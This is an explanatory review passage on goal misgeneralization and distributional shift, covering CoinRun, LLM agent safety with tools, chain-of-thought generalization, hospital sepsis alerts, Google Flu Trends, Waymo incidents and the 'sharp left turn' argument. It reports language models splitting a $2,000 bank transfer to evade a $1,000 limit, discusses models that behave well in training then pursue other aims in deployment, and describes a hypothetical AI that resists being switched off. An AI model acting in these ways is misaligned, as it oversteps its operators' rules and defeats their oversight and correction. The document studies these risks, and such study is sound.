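Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean a pattern in behaviour, so the term can apply even to a small game-playing network. They test for this pattern by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed program that pursues none. A case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the first probability is higher and the agent earns little reward.

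One experiment calculated the probability that a program was goal-directed, using a small grid where the goal had moved. A program that walked straight to the goal's old position scored 99.99%. One that had memorised a route, and got stuck when its starting point changed, scored about 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, which nobody has for a large system in a complex environment.

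CoinRun is good evidence that an agent's reward and skill don't determine its aim, and that a small change in the training levels can affect which aim it learns. It provides little evidence about how often useful systems learn the wrong aim, because the researchers deliberately chose training levels in which two aims coincided. They expect such coincidences to be common in complex environments, and mention human evolution as an analogy, but they did not measure how common they are.

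### From talking to acting

Developers have trained many language models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. If a model gets access to software tools, it has to apply the same rules to its actions. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether models still behave safely when they have tools.

Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, were in charge of transfers at a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to avoid the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. One version of the tool let forbidden transfers through, while the other blocked them and recorded the attempt.

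Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With the tool, the models attempted or made forbidden transfers at these rates:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
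| Appeal to an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one case, the model without the tool refused to send $2,000 because of the limit. With the tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. None of the requests were designed to trick the model, so a safety test based only on its replies would have missed the problem.

The comparison has weaknesses. The experiment compares bad advice in one condition with bad actions in the other, and a model that can't make a transfer can easily say that one is too large. The two versions of the tool are also hard to compare. Yu and colleagues removed randomness from the models' answers and report that both versions gave a model the same information. Yet in the $2,000 example, the model split the sum in one version and tried to send it all at once in the other, so something else must have differed.

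A shift from conversations in training to actions in use could plausibly explain the results, but the experiment didn't examine the models' training data. Poor skill with tools could also explain part of the gap. Both models are several generations old.

A more recent test, *AgentBoundary* (2026), gave agents 2,787 families of related tasks and measured both whether they finished authorised work and whether they stopped covert harm. Both matter because an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless. No system consistently did well on both. An add-on that corrects an agent's reasoning increased authorised work in all ten configurations, in eight of them without weakening protection against covert harm.

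Safe behaviour can also carry over to new tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using only 55 tasks with a file system, then tested them in eight other environments, including a database, a shopping site and Reddit. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. A defence called MAGE reduced this to 15.9% to 33.6%, and the paper's own method did better than MAGE in nearly all cases. These tests involve deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the defences would prevent an ordinary mistake like the split bank transfer.

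### Models built to fail outside training

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models for which two possible remedies for such gaps fail: training on more kinds of task and retraining regularly on recent tasks.

The simplest model had learned to imitate two characters. Both received the same multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. "Alice" answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After training on 1,500 example answers, the model responded as each character about half the time.

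The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, close to the model's 65% before the experiment, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer those labelled B, but it now almost always responded to them as the character that refused them. Training on B instead had the reverse effect.

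A simplified calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose character $i$ gives a share $w_i$ of the answers and earns an average reward $r_i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward over all answers. Training changes a score that determines each character's share, at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

If Alice earns 0.6 on A questions, Bob earns nothing, and each gives half the answers, the average reward is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and Bob's falls at the same rate. Rewards on B questions don't appear in the calculation, so training does nothing to preserve good behaviour on them.

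The calculation also applies to characters that do equally well in training. If one of them starts with a larger share, its lead grows as long as there are worse characters to displace. A small initial advantage can therefore affect how a model behaves in situations it never met in training.

Barzdukas and colleagues extended the design to test two kinds of shift:

- **Task coverage.** Questions carried one of six labels, and the model imitated 20 characters, each of which answered three labels and refused the other three. After training on A, D and F, accuracy on these was about 60%, and accuracy on B, C and E was zero.
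- **Time.** Questions carried a year from 2024 to 2027. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the second character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the third dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

In the second case, the model stays a year behind no matter how often developers retrain it, even though the questions never change. The population models in an earlier section also showed a steady lag, but it was caused by a changing environment.

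The researchers built these failures in. None of the characters in the time experiment answered the 2027 questions, so reinforcement learning could score well on them only by creating new behaviour, which it didn't do. The experiments show that a language model can succeed in training and fail outside it, but not how often ordinary training produces such models.

The basic result does not depend on the artificial labels alone. It also appeared when the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science questions, and in models with up to 27 billion parameters. But Barzdukas and colleagues had difficulty removing several artificial features at once.

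The more worrying case they had in mind was a model that behaves well in training so that developers won't change it, then pursues other aims once it recognises that it is in use. They cite evidence that leading models can often tell tests from real use, which such a model would need to do. Their own experiments involved no planning or deception, and they note that a model without hostile aims could fail in the same way.

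### Does step-by-step reasoning carry over?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that can combine familiar steps in new ways should be able to solve problems it has never seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the model's training data.

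Researchers trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the models had seen. The models solved puzzles with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied to APPLE, the first gives NCCYR, and the second then gives CCYRN.

The models solved every puzzle that used combinations of operations they had been trained on. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which used the second operation twice, their intermediate steps were right but only 0.01% of their final answers were. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four.

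Models trained on the operations in only one order and tested on the other gave correct answers with incorrect steps. They wrote out the steps in the order used in training, which gives the same result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Checking only the answers would miss this error, and checking only the steps would have missed the wrong answers in the earlier test.

The models quickly learned to solve the unfamiliar task after further training in which only about 15 in every 100,000 examples came from that task.

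Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, similar to that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, but the support for their claim comes from the experiments. They found similar trends when they further trained two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Other experiments show more transfer. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with three steps. The puzzles used five operations, such as reversing a string of symbols or removing duplicates. Accuracy on longer puzzles depended heavily on whether the model wrote out its steps:

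| Steps in the test puzzle | With written steps | Without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

The model did more than repeat whole solutions from training, but it still found longer puzzles harder. Its 99.3% accuracy on three-step puzzles corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per step. If that rate had stayed the same and errors were independent, the model would have solved 98% of the nine-step puzzles. Its actual score on those corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per step.

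Liang and colleagues prove that the error on a whole problem is at most a fixed multiple of the summed errors on its steps, and that this multiple doesn't depend on the number of steps. The result assumes that the model has trained on steps like those it will need, and that each written step contains everything needed for the next. When the researchers removed the current string and the list of remaining operations from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85% to 68%.

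*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found similar transfer under reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. A model trained on problems of at most four steps could also solve more complex ones. This happens only with the right training data, and simple examples are an important part of it.

These results don't directly refute those of Zhao and colleagues, whose models also failed on a new combination of familiar operations. The studies differ in how many operations the models were trained on, what the models output at each step and how much earlier training they had, and any of these might explain the disagreement. Training on only two operations in a few combinations puts little pressure on a model to learn them as separate, reusable steps.

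A model can also learn a good method and then stop using it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards from a function's output to the inputs that could have produced it. On new functions that resembled the training ones, it was right about 90% of the time, and still more than 80% of the time when it had to find more solutions. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose outputs differed in length from their inputs.

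On familiar types of problem, the model usually used the function's structure to work out the input piece by piece. On the harder ones, it often guessed whole inputs and checked them one at a time, in many cases until it ran out of space. If each digit of a six-digit input can be found separately, the search takes at most 60 attempts, ten per digit, whereas guessing the whole number can take up to a million.

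Pang and Wang then trained another model on a mix in which half the functions had exactly one input for each output. These functions were not clearly harder than the original training problems and were less like the difficult test problems, which required several solutions. The model still used the structured method almost twice as often on the difficult tests and scored much higher. When three quarters of the functions were of this kind, the model used the method even more but made more mistakes carrying it out, and was less accurate overall.

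As with CoinRun, the right kind of variety in training mattered more than similarity to the test. But the researchers could choose that variety because they had already seen how the first model failed.

All the models in this dispute are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their step-by-step reasoning sometimes failed on small changes and sometimes worked well beyond the training examples, so a good score on familiar problems is weak evidence that a model will solve unfamiliar ones.

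### Adjusting within an unfamiliar game

An agent that fails at first may still be safe if it can learn quickly from what happens. Wang and colleagues propose agents that work out what is unfamiliar about a task, choose a suitable response, and check the result before continuing.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests fast adjustment more directly. It puts agents in unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. A high score is evidence that an agent can work out a new task as it goes, provided its developers did not prepare it for similar games.

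A game also lets an agent learn that a move is bad by trying it, without doing lasting harm. The crocodiles in Australia learned about toads by trial and error, and many died. An agent learning to make bank transfers this way could empty an account before it had learned the rules. A high score in a game doesn't show whether an agent can recognise that a trial is too risky and stop. Some researchers try to encourage agents to stop in such cases with prompts that let them quit.

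Games also define success and check for it, so an agent that discovers how to win has found the aim its designers intended. The CoinRun agents received this feedback throughout training and still learned the wrong aim. They could not discover the mistake in the test levels because they were no longer learning. A workplace agent may adapt quickly to new software or a new office and still misunderstand what its users want, especially if nobody tells it when it is wrong.

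## Records of deployed systems in hospitals, forecasting and driving

Records of systems used in hospitals and on streets can show what benchmarks don't measure, including whether anyone noticed a problem, what they did about it and how long it took. The cause of a failure is hard to isolate from these records, because conditions change without warning when a hospital or taxi company uses a system, and the correct answers often arrive late or never, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the shift and know the correct answers.

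### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic Systems, to estimate each patient's risk and alert staff when it is high. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

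The nurses were right about the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tallied alerts in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
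| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Staff had 43% more alerts to check by the third week after the first case than three weeks before it, even though there were 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the change varied more among the smaller ones.

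Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were gone. This can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The other 410 alerts per day must have come from sicker patients, mistakes, or both. The study did not check which alerts were correct, so it cannot show whether the model had become less accurate.

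### Sicker patients or more mistakes?

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are more definite about Michigan. They call the alerts "spurious" and blame a change in the hospital's patients, which they say altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they knew the case firsthand, but their letter gives no figure for how many alerts were wrong.

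Their explanation amounts to a concept shift. A fever that had often meant a bacterial infection now often meant a virus, and a model given only the fever couldn't distinguish the two. Under a broad definition of sepsis, severe COVID-19 can itself count as sepsis, so such an alert could be correct but still of little use to a nurse whose instructions are written for bacterial infections.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a more recent evaluation, gives figures that help to separate a changed patient mix from model error. Patients had sepsis in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Overall, it raised an alert in about 14% of stays, with about six false alerts for every true one.

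If the share of patients with sepsis tripled to 10% and nothing else changed, the model would raise an alert in 17% of stays, and the share of true alerts would rise from about 15% to 36%. The number of alerts per stay would double only if almost a third of all patients had sepsis. With a model like this one, a doubling would therefore be a sign that false alarms had become more common among patients without sepsis. This is only a rough guide to 2020, because the hospitals in the earlier study counted alerts by day and may have used a quite different model.

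False alarms could have increased even if the program gave each patient the same score it would have given them in 2019, because the hospital may have had more patients of a kind the program had always got wrong. A hospital can only find out whether this happened by having doctors review the records of patients with and without alerts.

In the later evaluation, 13.6% of the model's predictions in the first two hours of a stay were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. A hospital that admits more patients per day will therefore get more alerts, even if the patients are no sicker. The evaluation did not track the model's accuracy over time, so it can't show whether it was declining.

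The Michigan model was already weak before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of almost 40,000 stays at the hospital in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. A doctor who checked its accuracy only in April 2020 could easily have blamed the pandemic for errors the model was already making.

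The hospital may have lost little by pausing the alerts, since there was no reliable evidence that sepsis warning systems improve patients' outcomes. But the pause could have delayed treatment for someone whose sepsis the model would have caught.

Most of the shifts that Finlayson and colleagues list are harder to notice than a pandemic. One program for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the picture. A routine update to a hospital's record software can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. After a celebrity's diagnosis becomes public, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model without showing its output to doctors, and that they make it easy for staff to report problems. Their list does not include estimates of how often each change does harm.

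### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. It could give an estimate sooner than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes this figure from its own surveillance, usually about two weeks late. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

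*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traces the problems to how Google built the first version. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence. Searches for high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the flu because both are in season in winter. The engineers removed such terms when they spotted them, but the program was still "part flu detector, part winter detector". In 2009 it missed the swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

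This was a shortcut, like recognizing cows by the grass behind them. Winter predicted flu in all the years Google used to build the program, so data from those years could not have exposed the mistake.

Google revised the program in 2009, and the new version made the opposite error. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Alarming news reports may have led healthy people to search for flu, but they seem unlikely to be the full explanation, because the errors lasted two years and the revised version had worked during other flu scares.

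Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's own search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 flu searches used to correspond to 100 doctor visits. If the suggestions lead to 500 more searches by people who don't have flu, the program will estimate 150 visits when there are still only 100. The same number of searches now corresponds to fewer visits, so this would be a concept shift, which Google caused by trying to make its search engine more helpful.

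The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms the program used. Lazer and colleagues instead looked for similar terms with another Google tool. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the program's errors.

Google Flu Trends made the same kind of error for two years, although the CDC's correct figures arrived only about two weeks late. Google could have used those figures to correct much of the error without knowing its cause, because the error in one week predicted the error in the next. A simple forecast based on older CDC figures and the time of year was wrong by 0.31 percentage points on average, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. A forecast that combined the two and also used Google's recent errors was wrong by 0.23.

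Lazer and colleagues do not report that these forecasting errors harmed any patient. Health officials could still check Google's estimates against the CDC's own figures.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A driverless car has less time to adapt than a forecaster, who can wait two weeks for a correction, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction soon blocks traffic. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco and put hundreds of traffic lights out of action, as eWeek reported in *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025).

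Waymo's cars have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

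KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to steer around them. The mayor asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

Dark traffic lights were a familiar input, and Waymo writes that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The shift was in how many lights were dark at once, and most of the damage came from overloading the people who were supposed to help.

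An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests per minute, and a power cut causes 200 to arrive. The queue grows by 120 each minute, so after five minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new request then has to wait $600/80 = 7.5$ minutes. In general, if $a$ requests arrive per minute and staff answer $c$, a request that arrives after $t$ minutes has to wait

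$$\frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}$$

minutes. After 20 minutes of the power cut, the wait is half an hour. Even if the power comes back after five minutes and requests fall to 40 per minute, staff need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

On an ordinary day, the same number of staff would be more than enough. Suppose the company has 10,000 cars, and each has a 0.4% chance of needing help in any minute. That makes an average of 40 requests per minute. If the cars need help independently, the number will almost always be between 20 and 60, well below the 80 that staff can handle. In the power cut, the chance rises to 2% for every car at once, which produces the 200 requests. The company would not have learned of this risk from years of ordinary days, because on those days the cars did not all need help for the same reason.

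Waymo has not said how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't calculate how long the queue was. Waymo also blames the traffic jams mainly on the power cut. That is plausible, since human drivers had to get through the same junctions, but the company has an interest in saying so.

Waymo plans to tell its cars about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation. If it works by letting cars cross without confirmation, fewer people will also be checking for mistakes.

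Stopping is often safest for a single car that can't handle a situation, but many cars stopping at once can block an ambulance. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that in China at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic.

### The car that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

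A better flood detector would not have been enough to prevent this, because the car had already detected the water. Its mistake was to slow down, which is sensible for a large puddle but does not keep the car out of a flood.

On the same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because Waymo owns them all and could apply the restrictions remotely. The crocodiles in Australia had no such advantage, because when one died from eating a toad, the others learned nothing from it.

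The restrictions were meant to keep cars away from floods on faster roads, but they did not change what a car would do if it met one. On 6 May, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Two weeks later, its cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. One stalled with the water almost up to its headlights, and another repeatedly tried to drive through flooded streets before it left its passenger, a newspaper reporter, stranded. Waymo then paused its service in six cities. The Atlanta streets may have been too slow for the restrictions to apply, or the water may have risen where Waymo didn't expect it.

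### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo made several attempts at a remedy in its other recall of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account, and the information about the events of November comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
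| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars recognise and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June |
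| 16 to 29 June | No new incident in the filing | Updated the software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| November | Three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | Stopped freeway service in all its markets after California banned it there |

Waymo said the incidents in May may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, because it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An unusual arrangement of cones could explain why a car failed to recognise a zone, but a car that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards could drive into a zone it had recognised.

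The update addressed both problems. It helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for staff to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

When California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, it called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency pointed out that the latest incidents, in construction zones, happened after Waymo had made corrections in response to incidents in May, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

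The repeated incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Neither Waymo nor the DMV said in their statements how many construction zones the cars had met, so the change in the incident rate can't be calculated from them. To use invented totals as an example, if the cars had met 1,000 construction zones around the time of the seven incidents in May and 3,000 around the time of the three in November, the rate would have fallen from 0.7% to 0.1%. If they had met only 300 in November, it would have risen to 1%. Waymo had expanded its service in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have met more construction zones than before.

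The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and one of Waymo's later changes was to get better at identifying planned construction zones. This is probably easier than teaching a car to handle every possible arrangement of cones, but it doesn't help when a lane closes suddenly after an accident.

### Staying off flooded streets

On 18 November, the day after the DMV announced its ban, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. The city centre had 2.31 inches of rain, almost as much as it usually gets in all of November, as Infobae reported in *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., but at least five cars got stuck during the storm. One passenger sat in a car at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff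 remotely moved it into the right-hand lane.

One of the cars blocked a junction, and another was disabled on a flooded boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests that the cars were unable or unwilling to drive through the water. If they stopped on purpose, stopping was a better response than the one in San Antonio, although it held up traffic. But city streets are slower than the road in San Antonio, and the April recall concerned only faster roads, so comparing the two floods doesn't show whether Waymo had improved its software between them.

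Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. as a precaution because more storms were forecast. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo had also paused the service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, a few days after the power cut.

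A pause of this kind removes the need to correct the system before it causes harm, because no car is on the road when the water rises. It works only if someone foresees the danger. Meteorologists can predict a big storm days ahead, but nobody predicted the substation fire.

### What crash rates per mile can show

These cases do not show how dangerous Waymo's cars are overall. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries.

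The newspaper did its own analysis, using crash data that the companies must report to NHTSA. A California State Assembly paper gives a total of 927 crashes for all companies in 12 months, and 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. These figures can't be combined into a crash rate, because the crashes involve several companies and the two periods differ. Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's taxi company Zoox claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, but they also supply much of the data, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

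A low average crash rate can also hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles a year and crash once per million miles, but a hundred times as often on flooded roads. If only 10,000 of those miles are on flooded roads, the cars will have about 100 ordinary crashes and one on a flooded road. If the ordinary rate then falls by 10% while the risk on flooded roads doubles, the total falls from 101 to 92. The company could truthfully report that its cars crashed less often overall, even though they had become twice as likely to crash on flooded roads.

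Crash rates also leave out most of the problems described above. The cars that blocked streets during the power cut did harm without hitting anything. The cars in the construction zones in November also hit nothing, though they may have done no harm. Crash rates don't include near misses either, such as when a worker has to jump out of a car's way.

People also drive into floods and past closure signs. Judging whether Waymo's cars handle these situations worse than people do would require knowing how often human drivers make the same mistakes on the same roads. A list of striking incidents can't show that, and news reports are more likely to cover a driverless car in a creek than one with a human driver.

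### Inferring a shift from outside

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both of Waymo's recall filings. Distributional shift may be the cause, because floods and closed lanes are much rarer than dry, open roads, but outsiders can't see how many floods were in the training data or what the software learned from them.

The filing on the San Antonio accident describes only what the car did, which fits two different causes. The software may have learned from so few floods that it treated deep water like a puddle. Or engineers may have given too much weight to avoiding sudden stops on fast roads, which can cause rear-end collisions. More training data on floods might have prevented the accident in the first case, but probably not in the second.

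The rarity of a situation is weak evidence that distributional shift caused a failure in it, since systems also fail in common situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. School buses are common on American roads, so a lack of examples seems a less likely cause, though particular positions of a bus may still have been rare in training.

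Outsiders had the same difficulty with the other two systems. Lazer and colleagues had to guess which searches Google was using. Epic's model is proprietary, so a hospital that finds it inaccurate can't easily tell whether its patients differ from those Epic used to develop the model or whether the model is poor everywhere.

Koh and colleagues could measure the effect of a shift on their benchmark because they could retrain the model on data from the new setting. Only the company can retrain the model in a deployed car. If it changed only the training data and the failures stopped, that would be some evidence of what had caused them. In the June update, Waymo changed how its cars recognise construction zones, how much weight the cars give these zones and how fast they drive in them. Even if the incidents had stopped, outsiders would not have known which change was responsible.

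## Arguments from human evolution to advanced AI

Waymo could recall its cars after one drove into a flood. Some AI researchers worry about future systems whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. There are no records of such failures to study, so much of the argument rests on a comparison with human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely heavily on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has five steps:

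1. Natural selection shaped human drives in an environment where following them usually helped people reproduce.
2. In a world with artificial sweeteners and contraception, people follow the same drives in ways that no longer do so.
3. Training likewise shapes an AI system on a limited range of situations.
4. A powerful system will meet situations unlike those in its training, and create some of them itself.
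5. Its behaviour there may therefore depart from what training seemed to instil.

The second step requires only that people's evolved liking for sugar also draws them to sweeteners with almost no calories. It doesn't require sweet food to make anyone ill, so it avoids the difficulties of the diet trials.

Biologists measure reproductive success by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach the next generation, including through relatives the individual helps. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) pointed out that our ancestors couldn't have eaten or had sex for the sake of fitness, because they had no such concept. People today understand the concept but still don't aim for it. They invent condoms, and would object if told to give up good food and calculate their fitness instead. An AI might similarly understand exactly what its developers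 wanted and not care about it.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* argues that people began to turn away from reproduction only thousands of years after they started farming, during a burst of new technology that included contraception. A long period of good behaviour may therefore not be a reliable sign of what comes next.

### The sharp left turn

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point when an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. He expects such a system to master fields like bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without evolving to build rockets.

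He expects abilities to carry over better than aims because people and machines can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. Experience also corrects mistaken beliefs, but does not correct aims in the same way. For example, running aground may lead a navigator to fix a wrong map, but nothing met at sea would show that the destination was wrong.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters switch it off. The training works, and the AI also gives good answers to moral questions. Once its abilities increase sharply, it works out that being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any of its goals, and it starts to resist.

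Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against this story, because he expects such answers before the turn. He admits that sceptics may therefore stay unconvinced until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. His prediction is therefore hard to test, since good behaviour before the turn neither refutes nor supports it.

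In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes sets out both Soares's case and the opposite one, that good behaviour carries over further than abilities do. He attributes part of the disagreement to how much people supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. In a discussion of his review, one participant argues that abilities will probably grow smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what is missing before the next, but concedes that AI systems improving themselves could disrupt this process. Another participant objects that the absence of a sharp left turn so far is a poor reason to expect there will never be one.

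### Did evolution have a target?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so people's failure to maximise their fitness is not a failure of training.

Peppered moths illustrate the problem. Pale moths were common in England until factories blackened the cities, where dark moths were harder for birds to see. Suppose a dark moth leaves four surviving offspring on average and a pale one three, and all offspring have their parent's colour. Dark moths would then rise from half the population to 88% in seven generations. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again. The numbers four and three are the moths' fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours each colour. Neither the moths nor the birds were trying to increase it.

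On this view, selection gave people many specific drives, and most of these still work. Parents still look after their children, and people still avoid injury, although cars have replaced many of the old dangers. In a 2022 poll, 78% of respondents had or wanted children. People also limited family size before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. People today may have the same desires as before but weigh them differently.

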